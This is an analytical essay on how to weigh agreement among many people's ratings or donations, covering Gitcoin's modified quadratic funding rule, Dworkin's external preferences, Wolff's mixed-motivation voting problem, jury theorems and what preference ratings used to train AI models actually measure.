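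The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to utilitarianism in the 1970s. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) describes his distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people should have. A white applicant might favour a law school that excludes black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, which is an external one. Dworkin also counted the wish for people one feels close to to do well as an external preference. He thought utilitarians should ignore all external preferences, since counting them makes a person's chance of getting what she wants depend on how much others like or respect her. In the example with two projects, the woman with nine sympathisers gets nearly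 all the money because the sympathisers' external preferences are counted.

Dworkin called including external preferences a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out would undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" doesn't settle whether to include them, because including them looks like counting twice only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument. Chang would still exclude sympathy that favours some people over others, because the calculation is supposed to be impartial. The economist John Harsanyi at first included people's special concern for family and friends in his utilitarian total, but later agreed with Dworkin that this concern should be left out.

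The case for the modified rule depends on this moral question. In the lighting example, if the satisfaction the four take in one another's benefit also counted, the right amount would be $39, and quadratic funding would need no correction. The same holds in general, because the formula maximises the total of whatever benefits the donors take into account. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that leaving sympathy out is a normative choice, and note that it is common in economics.

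Excluding every external preference would also exclude much of what people mean to express when they support something. Regan (1978) objected in *Glosses on Dworkin* that a large and varied democracy passes almost every law in response to such preferences. Minimum-wage laws, for example, depend on support from people who will not earn more but think the result is fairer. Many people probably give to open-source software for similar reasons. On the evidence reading, these donors can be useful informants, like the retired nurse.

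### Neighbours with stakes of their own

To follow Dworkin, a funder would have to subtract the part of each person's support that comes from sympathy and count the rest in full. Nobody can observe sympathy coefficients directly, and Miller and colleagues did not want to burden donors with questions about them. They use group membership instead, assuming that people tend to sympathise with members of their own groups.

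This substitute can make the rule discount too little or too much. If the nine sympathisers in the earlier example each belonged to a different group, and the woman they support belonged to a tenth, the modified rule would still calculate a subsidy of $90. If the two people who benefit from the other project were neighbours in one group, their project would get no subsidy, even if they had never met.

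Miller and colleagues suggest that a city could use neighbourhoods as the groups. Under the modified rule, the four people who want street lighting would then attract no subsidy unless someone from another neighbourhood also gave. Each would donate only as long as another dollar was worth at least a dollar to her. The table compares the outcomes with and without sympathy. Net benefit is the four people's direct benefit minus the funding, and its maximum is $40.9, with funding of $19.

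| | Quadratic funding | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|
| No sympathy: funding | $19 | $4 |
| No sympathy: net benefit | $40.9 | $28.2 |
| Coefficients of 1/3: funding | $39 | $9 |
| Coefficients of 1/3: net benefit | $34.8 | $37.1 |

The modified rule does better when the neighbours have this much sympathy for one another, because spending too little then does less harm than spending too much. It does much worse when they have none, because people who only live on the same dark street lose most of their funding to a correction they don't need. In this example, the modified rule is better only when the coefficients exceed about 0.28, so each person has to care about the other three combined about 85% as much as she cares about herself.

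Gitcoin could not group donors by neighbourhood and had little other information about them. It looked at public digital records of event attendance and membership in organisations, but only about 20% of donors had such records. It then tried putting donors in the same group only if they had given to exactly the same set of projects. Colluding donors could easily avoid being grouped by each making a few tiny gifts to a different set of other projects. Gitcoin finally treated each project as a group whose members were its donors. A donor's weight in a group was the share of her total giving that went to that project, so tiny gifts made little difference.

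With these groups, the rule no longer depends on whether donors know or care about one another. Suppose four people each give $1 to project A. If each of them also gives $1 to a different second project, A's calculated subsidy is $6. If they all give $1 to the same second project, the subsidy is zero, because they then belong to the same groups. It is also zero if they give only to A, since funding A puts them all in A's group and they belong to no other. Like the earlier score based on what people fund together, the formula doesn't distinguish copying from a common need, and it also penalises careful donors who separately identified the two best projects.

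The clearest target of the rule was fraud. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) describes a project called Crypto Babes Club, which received donations of similar size from 207 accounts that had all appeared at about the same time and had given to nothing else. With gifts of $1 each, quadratic funding would produce a subsidy of $42,642, while the modified rule would produce none. If one person controlled all 207 accounts, nobody loses a legitimate claim. But Gitcoin adds that even if the donors were real people, they would still be "really misaligned with the larger community". That complaint is different from fraud, because two hundred people who want something that others don't want still have their own interests in getting it. Gitcoin advises against the rule for tight-knit groups and warns that it may be hard on new projects and on those with a narrowly focused community.

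### Rounds, money and simulations

From late 2023, when the modified rule was introduced, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. According to Miller and colleagues, 32 of them, distributing about $4 million, used the modified rule or a hybrid that takes a weighted average of the two rules' results. They give an adoption rate of 89% and at one point apply it to the number of rounds, but 32 out of 38 is 84%, and 89% matches the share of the money. Gitcoin had reported a larger total, over $5.5 million, in October 2024.

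Round managers could choose either rule, so the figures suggest that they found the new one acceptable. But the figures don't reflect 32 separate decisions, because Gitcoin runs some of the rounds itself, and its data lead, Umar Khan, said in 2024 that "we shifted almost all of our rounds" to the modified rule. The paper also discloses that one of its authors worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the research.

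The organisers can run both formulas on the same donations to see exactly which projects gain and lose. *GG22 Retrospective* reports that in one round the modified rule raised Open Source Observer's subsidy from $872 to $2,447 and reduced VoiceDeck's from $5,000 to $3,138. In a round on Giveth, another donation platform, 58 of 75 projects received more than they would have under ordinary quadratic funding and 15 received less, according to *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024). Giveth was pleased that most projects benefited, but when the pool is fixed, taking money from a few large recipients and spreading it among the rest will usually benefit most projects, whether or not they deserve more.

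Miller and colleagues also tested the rule in simulations, where they could set everyone's benefits and sympathies and calculate the best possible result. They simulated 25 people in five groups of five, all deciding how much to give to one project. The groups differed in how much they typically valued it. They varied the total weight each person gave to everyone else's benefit, from a tenth of the weight given to their own to twice as much. They also varied whether people cared only about their own group or equally about all 24 others. In 50 trials for each combination, the modified rule came closer to the best result than quadratic funding or plain donations at every level of sympathy tested.

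This supports the claim that the rule can help when people are sympathetic, but not a general preference for the rule. Quadratic funding is already optimal when people have no sympathy. The simulations also don't include a project that only one group values, such as the lighting on a single street.

The modified rule did well even when people's sympathies had nothing to do with the groups. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups need not be accurate. But the rule may have done well because sympathy of any kind makes quadratic funding spend too much, and the modified rule spends less. If so, a flat cut in every subsidy might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The simulations also assumed an unlimited pool of money. Gitcoin's subsidies always add up to the same amount, so the rule can help there only by moving money to better projects. The simulations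 couldn't test that because they had only one project.

### The round managers' verdicts

Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers for between 15 minutes and an hour each. They left out Gitcoin's employees, who might have wanted to present it favourably, as well as donors and grant recipients, who might have preferred whichever rule gave more to their own projects. The questions were open-ended, and the managers said what they liked and disliked about each rule.

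Six of the eight managers complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured popular projects. Some said donors had no time to read every project's description and chose names they recognised, so a team could gain more by advertising than by improving its work. One of the six thought this effect would fade, because projects that attracted attention but failed to deliver eventually lost support. One of the other two managers had no complaints about ordinary quadratic funding and praised it for using the wisdom of the crowd.

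All eight managers thought the modified rule distributed money better. Five said it gave a clearer signal of which projects would benefit the community as a whole, and three called it fairer. One of the five wanted money to go to the right projects, "Not the ones who look right, but the ones that are right". This is the evidence reading, because it assumes that some projects are better regardless of how much support they have. Another manager hesitated over the word "fair" and settled on "the most accurate depiction of what the total voting pool wanted most". Accuracy here means measuring what people want, which is closer to the interest reading. A third called the rule fairer because it recognised the people who were building things, who this manager thought needed more of a voice. That gives people extra weight for contributing, which neither reading requires.

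The same manager raised the most serious objection, which is that the rule penalises donors who independently come to support the same projects after watching them deliver over several rounds. The manager said that this had happened. The objection is correct as a point about evidence, because separate judgements that agree are stronger evidence than the rule allows. Donors who each depend on the same projects could make a similar objection about their interests.

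Half of the managers also worried that the new rule gave people less reason to take part. Any new donor increased a project's calculated subsidy under the old rule, but under the new one, someone who gives to only one project may add only their own gift. Another manager saw this as an advantage because people who wanted their gifts to attract a subsidy would have to support several projects.

The interviews are good evidence that people who had run rounds preferred the new results, but much weaker evidence that those results were better, because the managers had no independent measure of quality to compare them with. Impressions also had a large influence on the choice of rule. An earlier version guaranteed that the subsidy would grow more and more slowly as a group gave more. In practice it spread the money so evenly that staff, managers and grant recipients could not see how it favoured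 the "good" projects, and the researchers replaced it with a version that lacked the guarantee. The people involved already had views about which projects were good, and they judged the formula partly by whether its results matched those views.

To show that the discount improves decisions on the evidence reading, researchers would need people who didn't know which rule had favoured each project to assess later what the projects had achieved. On the interest reading, they would need to ask the projects' users how much they gained or lost. Eight managers from one community can't provide either kind of information. Their unanimous views are also correlated, because they share colleagues and ideas about what a good project looks like.

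## Whether people are giving a judgement, making a claim or reporting their own interests

Two of Gitcoin's round managers praised the same rule, one for finding the right projects and the other for measuring what people wanted. Voters and survey respondents may divide in the same way, with some answering what is best for everyone and others what is best for themselves. When a tally mixes these answers, the majority can be wrong both about what is best for everyone and about what is best for most of the people answering.

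### A majority that reveals neither

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gave an example in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994) using percentages of an electorate, which can also describe 100 people voting on the family-alert default. Suppose alerts would benefit 40 of them and harm the other 60. In each group, 20% think alerts are best for all and 80% think no alerts are. The 40 vote for what is best for themselves, while the 60 vote for what they think is best for all.

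| | For alerts | Against alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The 40, voting on their own interests | 40 | 0 |
| The 60, voting on the common good | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 48 |

Alerts won by 52 to 48. They would have lost by 60 to 40 if everyone had voted on their own interests, and by 80 to 20 if everyone had voted on the common good. A developer who saw only the result would be wrong to conclude either that alerts are in most people's interests or that most people think alerts serve the common good.

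Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, replies that the cause is a mistake by the 12 who voted for alerts, not mixed motives. She takes the common good in the example to be whatever is in the interest of most people, so these voters misjudged it. Without mistakes, she argues, a mixture does no harm. Suppose everyone has an equal stake and votes on their own interests, so that the option that is better for more people wins. If one voter switches to voting for the common good and judges it correctly, her vote either stays the same or moves to the option that was already winning. The same is true of each later voter who switches. She also describes a case in which all 100 vote on their own interests and 12 of the 60 misjudge theirs, which again gives 52 to 48 without any mixed motives.

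Wolff had allowed for the mistakes. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) quotes his key assumption that "morally motivated individuals can make a mistake about what morality requires." Berndt Rasmussen goes too far when she says that mixed motives have nothing to do with the problem. In her own case, only members of the 60 make mistakes. If one in five of the 40 misjudged their interests too, alerts would get 32 + 12 = 44 votes and lose. An error rate of one in five is harmless if everyone votes on their own interests or everyone votes on the common good. It changes the result in Wolff's example because the 40 don't try to judge the common good, so all the mistakes come from the 60 and help the same side.

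When some people rate their own interests and others rate what is best for everyone, the ratings can hide a minority's losses from a developer even if nobody is mistaken. Suppose the true stakes of the 900 and the 100 average +0.6 and −0.7, as their ratings did, so that the average for all 1,000 people is +0.47. If the 100 are public-spirited and well informed, they will rate the default at +0.47, its average effect on everyone. The sum of the ratings then rises from +470 to +587. The developer makes the same decision as before, but can no longer tell from the ratings that 100 people would lose by it. A developer who wants to protect a minority that always loses, or to find the most serious individual complaint, needs that information.

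### Which question people answer

Most evidence about people's motives comes from elections. Political scientists have long debated whether people who vote on the state of the economy are pocketbook voters, who reward a government when they themselves have been doing well, or sociotropic voters, who reward it when the country has. Lovett (2022), in *Voter Motivation*, warns against treating this as a contrast between selfishness and altruism. A sociotropic voter may care about the national economy only because she expects to do well when it does, so she may be voting on her own interests even if she ignores her recent finances. Many studies have found that governments lose support in bad times, but this finding fits either motive.

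Lovett doubts that American voters often choose candidates for their positions on issues. When interviewers ask people what they like about the candidates, fewer than 20% mention any such position. Many people also take their positions from the party they already support. When voters find they disagree with their preferred candidate on an issue, they more often change their mind about the issue than about the candidate. If some of the 900 formed their views on the family-alert default this way, their ratings show which side their community is on. Those ratings are weak evidence about what is right, because these people would also have taken the opposite position if their leaders had. The ratings are also weak evidence about how much alerts would help them.

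Experiments on group loyalty suggest that people may be answering a third question. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided people into groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, then asked them to share out money among the other participants. According to Lovett, participants preferred that their own group get more than the other group, even when a different choice would have given everyone more. They gained nothing personally by this, and it didn't serve the common interest either. Berndt Rasmussen's argument that mixtures are harmless covers only people who vote for themselves or for everyone. She shows that in a close vote, a single vote cast for the good of a subgroup, such as a family, can defeat the common interest.

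Rating one default for a developer differs from choosing a US president. Party loyalty probably matters less when no party has taken a side, and a question about one's own family is more concrete than one about a government's programme. The election research is therefore a better guide to how answers can go wrong than to how many of the 1,000 answered each question.

Wording affects answers as well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, drew on older survey research in which many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Adding "I don't know" to the options also changed the results sharply. The researchers looked for the same problem in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's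 scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently phrased request for much the same thing. Only three pairs of prompts had the same meaning, so the percentage might be quite different for other prompts. In a small extra survey, about 13% of participants scored equivalent prompts inconsistently.

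If rephrasing a question without changing its meaning can move answers this much, changing "best for you" to "best for everyone" could easily move them further. A developer can test this by randomly splitting participants between the two wordings and asking a third group a question that mentions neither. If the third group's answers resemble those about "you", most people were probably thinking of themselves. The test fails when the two wordings get the same answers, which might happen among the 900 if people assume that other families are like their own.

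Discussion can also help distinguish judgements from interests. The economist Joseph McMurray notes that if people share the same interests and disagree only about the facts, enough deliberation might bring them to agree, with one side admitting an error. If their interests conflict, they can agree on every fact and still vote differently. A developer could therefore show both communities the data that would change the retired nurse's mind, and ask again. People whose answers stay the same may have reported an interest, although they may also be stubborn or value privacy differently.

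### Answers as evidence about the people who give them

A view between the evidence and interest readings treats each answer as evidence about the interests of the person who gave it. The man with the ill sister says that alerts would be good for him, but he could be wrong. His sister might stop using the assistant, or the alert might come too late for him to help.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (1994) sets out a jury theorem for this case in a paper later published as *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*. A voter's true interest is the preference she would have if she were completely informed, and her competence is the probability that she votes for the option that serves it. The outcome is correct if a majority would have chosen it had all voters been completely informed. If the voters on both sides are equally competent, and more likely to be right than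 wrong, the majority's true interests will probably prevail, and the probability approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

Mistakes about their own interests make people's vote closer. Suppose alerts are in the interests of 90% of people, and everyone has a 70% chance of recognising their own interest. The expected vote for alerts is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%. A developer who assumed that everyone had voted in their own interest would think 34% of people stood to lose, when only 10% do.

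If competence differs between the two sides, the larger side needs a large enough lead in numbers to make up for it. Miller's condition is

(size of larger side) / (size of smaller side) > (*p*ₛ − ½) / (*p*ₗ − ½),

where *p*ₛ and *p*ₗ are the average competence of the smaller and larger sides. The condition also explains Wolff's result. The 40 always vote for what benefits them, so their competence in this sense is 1. The 60 vote against their own interests one time in five, so theirs is 0.8. The right-hand side is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, and the left-hand side is 60/40, or 1.5, so the larger side loses. With 63 people on that side and 37 on the other, it would win. The condition doesn't depend on why people vote against their own interests. They may be ignorant of them or, as in Wolff's example, be thinking about something else.

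The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this theorem, and a similar one by Christian List and Kai Spiekermann, as part of a semi-epistemic view of democracy. On this view there is still a correct collective decision, but each voter is tracking a different fact, so the correct decision can change as people join the electorate. If people's answers are ordinary evidence of what is right, the right default is the same whether the developer asks ten people or 10,000, and asking more people only helps to find it. But if the right default depends on what is good for each person, adding 900 people who need alerts can make alerts the right default when they were wrong before.

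The same encyclopedia notes that the correct decision could instead be the one with the largest sum of stakes. In 2016 Pivato proved a theorem that can be read as a jury theorem for this standard. It is still an open question whether a democracy finds the best option more easily when people say what they think is good for themselves or what they think is good for all. Most people know their own families better than other people's, which favours asking them about their own interests. But the nurse has seen many families in a crisis, and a developer who asked only about her own interests would learn nothing from that experience.

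Miller's evidence that majorities correct individual errors is encouraging but limited. On 127 multiple-choice tests he had given to students, the average student answered about 62% of the questions correctly, while the most popular answers were correct about 87% of the time. But some questions had a tempting wrong option, and students gave the same wrong answers to them term after term. Students who had never met shared an error because they had read the same misleading question. Members of both communities could likewise share an error because they had read the same description of family alerts.

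He also used American survey data from 1984 and 1988 to simulate two votes on each of several issues, one in which people voted on the issue directly and one in which they voted for the candidate they thought agreed with them. The two votes had similar results even though many people misjudged the candidates' positions. This shows that errors about candidates largely cancel out between people with conflicting preferences. The comparison takes people's positions on the issues as given, so it doesn't test whether those positions served their interests.

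### The 1,000 ratings as estimates of stakes

For the family-alert ratings, the intermediate view requires an estimate of each community's true average stake. Suppose that, before seeing any ratings, the developer thinks each community's average is as likely to be negative as positive and has a variance of 1, which is as uncertain as the scale allows. Let the errors be the same as in the evidence calculation, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 within each community. They are now errors that people make about their own stakes. If a community's average rating has error variance *e*, the best estimate of its true average stake is

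(average rating) × 1 / (1 + *e*).

The larger the shared error, the closer the estimate moves to zero.

| | Large community | Small community |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 900 | 100 |
| Average rating | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Estimated average stake | +0.55 | −0.63 |
| Estimated total stake | +490 | −63 |

The total is about +427, so the developer accepts the default. The effective number of informants, about ten in each community, affects how far the estimates move towards zero. It doesn't replace the number of people, which is still 900 in one community and 100 in the other.

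Shared error has a much larger effect on the developer's confidence. If all errors were independent, the total would be about +470 with a standard error of about 32, and the default would almost certainly be beneficial on balance. With shared error, the standard error is about 274, so the total is only about 1.6 standard errors above zero, and there is roughly a 6% chance that the default does more harm than good. Even if the 900 shared their errors completely, their estimated average would be +0.30 and the total would still be about +207.

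The default would do net harm only if the large community's true average stake were below about +0.07. That could happen if, for example, its leaders had told people that alerts reach families in time when they rarely do. That one false belief would have inflated hundreds of ratings. The developer therefore has most to gain from checking what alerts would do for the 900, using information that doesn't come from them or their leaders. If the ratings are instead read as evidence of what is right, the developer has more to gain from finding informants in other communities.

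The calculation also depends on the developer's prior beliefs. A developer who was already fairly sure that alerts make little difference to anyone would move both estimates much further towards zero. With a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the total falls to about +235. The decision stays the same, but the 900 could object that the developer had halved its estimate of their interests because of its own assumptions.

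Some answers are claims that the developer shouldn't treat as estimates. A woman who doesn't want her family called, even though she knows a call might save her life, may be claiming that the decision is hers rather than misjudging her interests. The intermediate view excludes this possibility because it defines her true interest as what she would prefer with full information and treats any other answer as a mistake. If she already has the information, the developer should leave her answer unchanged. If the developer suspects she lacks it, it can tell her and ask again, which is better than adjusting her answer without her knowledge.

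### Whether the ratings have one right answer

The ratings help somewhat in choosing between these views. As the evidence calculation showed, if there is a single truth and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the gap of 1.3 between the two averages is about 2.8 standard errors. A gap that large would happen by chance roughly once in 200 times. If each community has a stake of its own, with the prior used above, a gap of 1.3 is ordinary, and the two averages are about 16 times as probable as they are under a single truth.

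This is evidence against the model of one truth, but its strength depends heavily on the correlation. If the correlation within each community is 0.5, the averages are only about 1.3 times as probable under separate stakes as under one truth, and the developer learns almost nothing from the comparison. Separate truths also don't have to be separate interests, since on a relativist view each community could have its own right answer. Two communities with different standards of privacy could produce these ratings without anyone considering what they stood to gain.

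### The reading built into training on ratings

Developers who train a model on human ratings rarely record which question the raters had in mind. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors distinguish elicited preferences, which are the choices raters make when asked, from welfare preferences, which concern a rater's own good, and all-things-considered preferences, which can also include her values and her concern for others. In Wolff's example, the 40 voted on their welfare and the 60 on their view of everything that mattered, but the developer received 100 elicited preferences that looked alike.

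Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual assumption that conflicting ratings are noise around one truth has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Where raters disagree, many developers reduce the minority's influence by taking a majority vote on each comparison and training the model on the winner alone. This treats a response that 51% of raters favoured the same as one that 99% favoured, and discards information about how many people would have preferred the other response.

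The second step comes when the developer trains the assistant to get high scores. In an idealised case, training multiplies the odds that the assistant gives response A rather than response B by

e^(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

where *r* is the score and β determines how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that offers to call the user's family to one that doesn't, and the developer keeps the full proportion. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preferred reply leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the assistant was equally likely to give either reply before training and β is 10, it will give the preferred one about 98% of the time afterwards.

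If the ratings are evidence of which reply is better, this can be the right result. When enough raters judge independently, a 60% majority is strong evidence that the reply they prefer is better, and an assistant should nearly always give the better reply. If the ratings instead report the raters' own interests, 40% of people might be worse off with the majority's reply, and they would get the one they prefer about one time in 50. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the developer can't tell from the training data which applies.

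Ratings of this kind lean towards judgement. A rater usually compares replies to somebody else's prompt, so neither reply will affect her. But she may choose the reply she would want to receive, and a rater with a violent relative may notice a danger that others miss in calling the family. Her choice is partly a report of her own interests and partly evidence about how the reply would affect people like her.

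### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before deciding how to combine ratings, developers should find out whether the ratings express preferences at all. In another dataset, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a model's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as *non-attitudes*, meaning answers from someone with no real view, and 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. They acknowledge that this classification takes judgement, and the proportions apply only to inconsistent answers.

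The researchers then tested how rater inconsistency affects the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If inconsistency were random noise around a common truth, removing it would not shift the average in one direction.

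If the ratings are evidence of how harmful the prompts are, there is a good case for the filter. Someone who gives the same content two very different scores must be wrong at least once, and raters with larger errors should have less weight. But raters can be consistent and still be wrong. If many consistent raters have learned to call any mention of a reactor harmful, the filter removes errors that would partly have cancelled out and leaves the error these raters share. Part of the 13-point difference may also come from the scale. A person who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so high scores can make a rater look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a model trained on the ratings.

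The interest reading hardly applies to these ratings. People who live near a reactor have the most at stake in whether an assistant explains how to sabotage one, and removing a rater doesn't remove any of them from the developer's concern. The interest reading would matter more for the family-alert default. Suppose alerts would benefit 60 people by 0.5 each and harm 40 people by 0.5 each, so the true total is +10. Half of the 60 have never thought about alerts and give a different answer each time. If the developer filters them out, the total becomes 30 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5, or −5, and the developer rejects a default that would do more good than harm.

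On the intermediate view, the developer can ignore what those 30 people said but has to keep them in the count. The developer could estimate their stakes from the 30 people whose answers are stable, which gives +10 again. This assumes that people with stable and unstable answers have similar interests. The assumption has some support, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and psychology explained little or none of the difference in consistency. But the 13-point difference in harm scores is evidence against it, because it suggests that the two kinds of rater can differ in their answers as well as in their reliability.

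No filter for consistency can detect the mixture in Wolff's example, because a rater who always thinks of her own good and one who always thinks of everyone's will each repeat their own answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the question to detect such differences, and a developer could use the same interviews to ask whose good the raters had in mind.

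## What the agreement comes from

Even if interviews showed that all 900 members of the large community had judged what is best for everyone, the developer would still not know why their judgements agree. They may each have seen what happens to families in a crisis, or they may have repeated what a leader told them. Their ratings could have the same correlation either way, so a discounting scheme based only on correlation would give them the same weight, even though the weight they should have depends on why they agree.

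### Six causes of agreement

Suppose several hundred nurses in different hospitals have each watched relatives arrive too late, and all of them favour family alerts. They agree because each learned the same truth independently. One nurse's mistakes don't help predict another's, so every nurse counts in full on the evidence reading. On the interest reading, those whom alerts would affect count in full.

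People who copy or defer add little evidence beyond what their source knows. Deference can still be sensible, and Pivato cites a 1994 result by Estlund that opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, make a majority more reliable. If answers are treated as claims of interest, a woman who copies her leader's answer keeps her whole claim, because the decision affects her however she formed her view. But her answer may be poor evidence of what alerts would do for her, so the developer has to count her claim and find some other way to learn what she has at stake.

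People can also agree because their circumstances are similar. Those who live near their relatives, for example, would benefit from alerts in the same way. If their voices are treated as claims of interest, each person counts in full. If they are treated as evidence, 900 reports from one kind of household give precise information about that kind but little about any other.

Sometimes an organisation asks real people to reply and tells them what to say. On the evidence reading, the developer should consider the campaign's argument once and add only what supporters found out for themselves. On the interest reading, everyone affected counts, including people no campaign reached. If a campaign brings in 500 replies from people with ill siblings, the developer learns that at least 500 such people exist, but not whether they outnumber people with dangerous relatives, who may have had nobody to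 organise them.

One actor can also reply under many false identities, or a developer or participant can have a language model answer as hundreds of invented people. These invented people have no relatives and nothing to lose, and nobody has asked the real people they imitate about their claims.

| Cause of agreement | Weight as evidence | Weight as claims of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent contact with the truth | Each person in full | Each affected person in full |
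| Copying or deference | About as many informants as there are sources | Each affected person in full, though the answers may misstate the stakes |
| Similar circumstances and stakes | Strong on their own circumstances, weak on other people's | Each affected person in full |
| Organised campaign by real people | The campaign's argument once, plus what supporters found out themselves | Each affected person in full, whether or not they replied |
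| One actor with many false identities | One informant | One claimant |
| Artificial respondents on one language model | One imperfect source | None, but the people they imitate keep their claims |

Agreement in real groups has several causes. Most of the 900 probably have some experience of their own, some trust in their leaders and some relatives they worry about. No single weight in the table fits them, so the developer has to estimate how much of their agreement each cause explains.

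### False identities

A person who controls 200 accounts has only one person's view of the facts and one person's interests at stake, so the other 199 accounts add no weight, whether agreement is treated as evidence of what is right or as a claim of interest. This makes fraud the least controversial reason for discounting agreement, but it doesn't justify discounting the agreement of 200 real people.

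Buterin's 2019 rule for public funding, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, treats the two cases alike. Under ordinary quadratic funding, two accomplices could each give a large sum to a fake project that returns the money to them, and keep the subsidy. Buterin's rule therefore multiplies each pair's subsidy by

*M* / (*M* + *T*),

where *M* is a constant that the organisers choose. *T* measures how much the pair gives to the same projects. For each project, the rule takes the square root of the product of their two gifts, and then it adds up the results.

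Suppose ten accounts each give $9 to one project and nothing to any other, and *M* is $1. Ordinary quadratic funding would produce a subsidy of $810. Under Buterin's rule, *T* is 9 for every pair, so the multiplier is 0.1 and the subsidy falls to $81. However much the ten accounts give, their subsidy can never exceed $90. Buterin says the coordination his rule guards against could come from fake accounts or, more benignly, from two family members who care about each other.

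If one person owns all ten accounts, the rule still gives that person $81 too much. If the accounts belong to ten strangers who each need the project, the rule takes away $729 that they would keep under the interest reading. It gives the fraud too much and the strangers too little because it measures joint giving, which is the same in both cases.

An identity check can avoid both mistakes. As a step in this direction, Buterin suggests giving each account its own constant, with a smaller one for accounts that have passed a weaker check. A developer could more simply estimate the number of separate people. If it thinks each of 900 accounts has a 95% chance of having a separate person behind it, it should expect 855 claimants. This applies a discount only in proportion to the developer's doubt about identity.

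Similar answers can be a good reason to doubt that accounts belong to different people, as with the 207 accounts that supported Crypto Babes Club on Gitcoin. Suppose an organiser who can't check them thinks there is a 90% chance that one person owns them all and a 10% chance that 207 people do. The expected number of people is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 207, or about 22, so each account should count for about a tenth of a person. If a later check finds that the accounts belong to 207 people, each person should count in full.

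### One voting record, three explanations

A participant in the discussion of Buterin's rule proposed using the same idea for voting. The more two people's votes had agreed in past polls, the less influence they would have in the next one. Past votes can't supply the right weights, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 900 people vote yes or no on a long series of proposals. Their leader is equally likely to favour or oppose each one. Each person is a *copier*, who on each proposal copies the leader with probability one half and otherwise tosses a coin. Each copier therefore votes with the leader 75% of the time, and any two copiers' votes have a correlation of 0.5², or 0.25.

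Now suppose that the 900 are *claimants*, who never discuss the proposals and have no leader. Each proposal is equally likely to help or harm the community's typical household. On each proposal, every household has a 75% chance of being affected the same way as the typical one, independently of the others, and everyone correctly judges what is good for their own household and votes accordingly. Any two members' votes again have a correlation of 0.25.

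Among both copiers and claimants, a hidden coin toss sets a direction for each proposal, and each person independently follows it with a probability of 75%. The two groups therefore have the same probability of producing any given set of votes, as well as the same correlations, so a longer record or a better statistical method wouldn't help the developer tell them apart.

The votes nevertheless mean different things depending on whether the voters are copiers or claimants. Suppose the latest proposal passes by 675 to 225. If the voters are copiers, the developer learns only that the leader is in favour. A leader who is right 60% of the time would move even odds that the proposal is right to 3 to 2, and having 9,000 followers would not change that. If the voters are claimants with equal stakes, 450 more people gain than lose.

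A third population, made up of *observers*, produces the same record. Each observer independently judges whether a proposal is right and is correct 75% of the time. The truth about the proposal takes the place of the hidden coin. If 675 observers vote yes and 225 vote no, the odds that the proposal is right are 3⁴⁵⁰ to 1, a number with 215 digits.

Any rule that uses only the votes has to treat copiers, claimants and observers the same way. The discount from the signal argument, for example, would give each person a weight of about 0.067 and the whole group about 60 votes. If the votes are evidence, that is too many for copiers, who add nothing to their leader's opinion, and too few for observers. It is also too few for claimants, whose votes count because they have a stake.

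The participant who proposed the voting rule explicitly assumed that voting is a problem of extracting information. That assumption excludes the claimants, but the developer still cannot tell copiers from observers.

### What data would separate the causes

The developer could usefully add questions whose answers it already knows, such as how often alerts reached families in time in an unpublished trial. Observers' mistakes on such questions would be nearly uncorrelated, while copiers would make the same mistakes. With 900 participants, adding questions would improve the estimate more than adding people, because each question gives only one new sample of the shared error. About 50 questions would be enough to estimate an error correlation of 0.1 with a standard error of roughly 0.02. But people may get their facts from newspapers and their values from their elders, so a correlation measured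 on facts may not apply to judgements about privacy.

Some questions can be answered only later. A defender of Buterin's proposal suggested returning part of each contribution after some years, depending on what share of people then thought the project had been a good idea. This might be necessary because of a scheme raised in the same discussion, in which two accomplices run separate publicity campaigns for fake projects and never fund the same one, so that their supporters look unconnected. The defender replied that it seems impossible to distinguish a project that benefits people from one that has tricked them into thinking it does. Later opinion would help unless people were still fooled.

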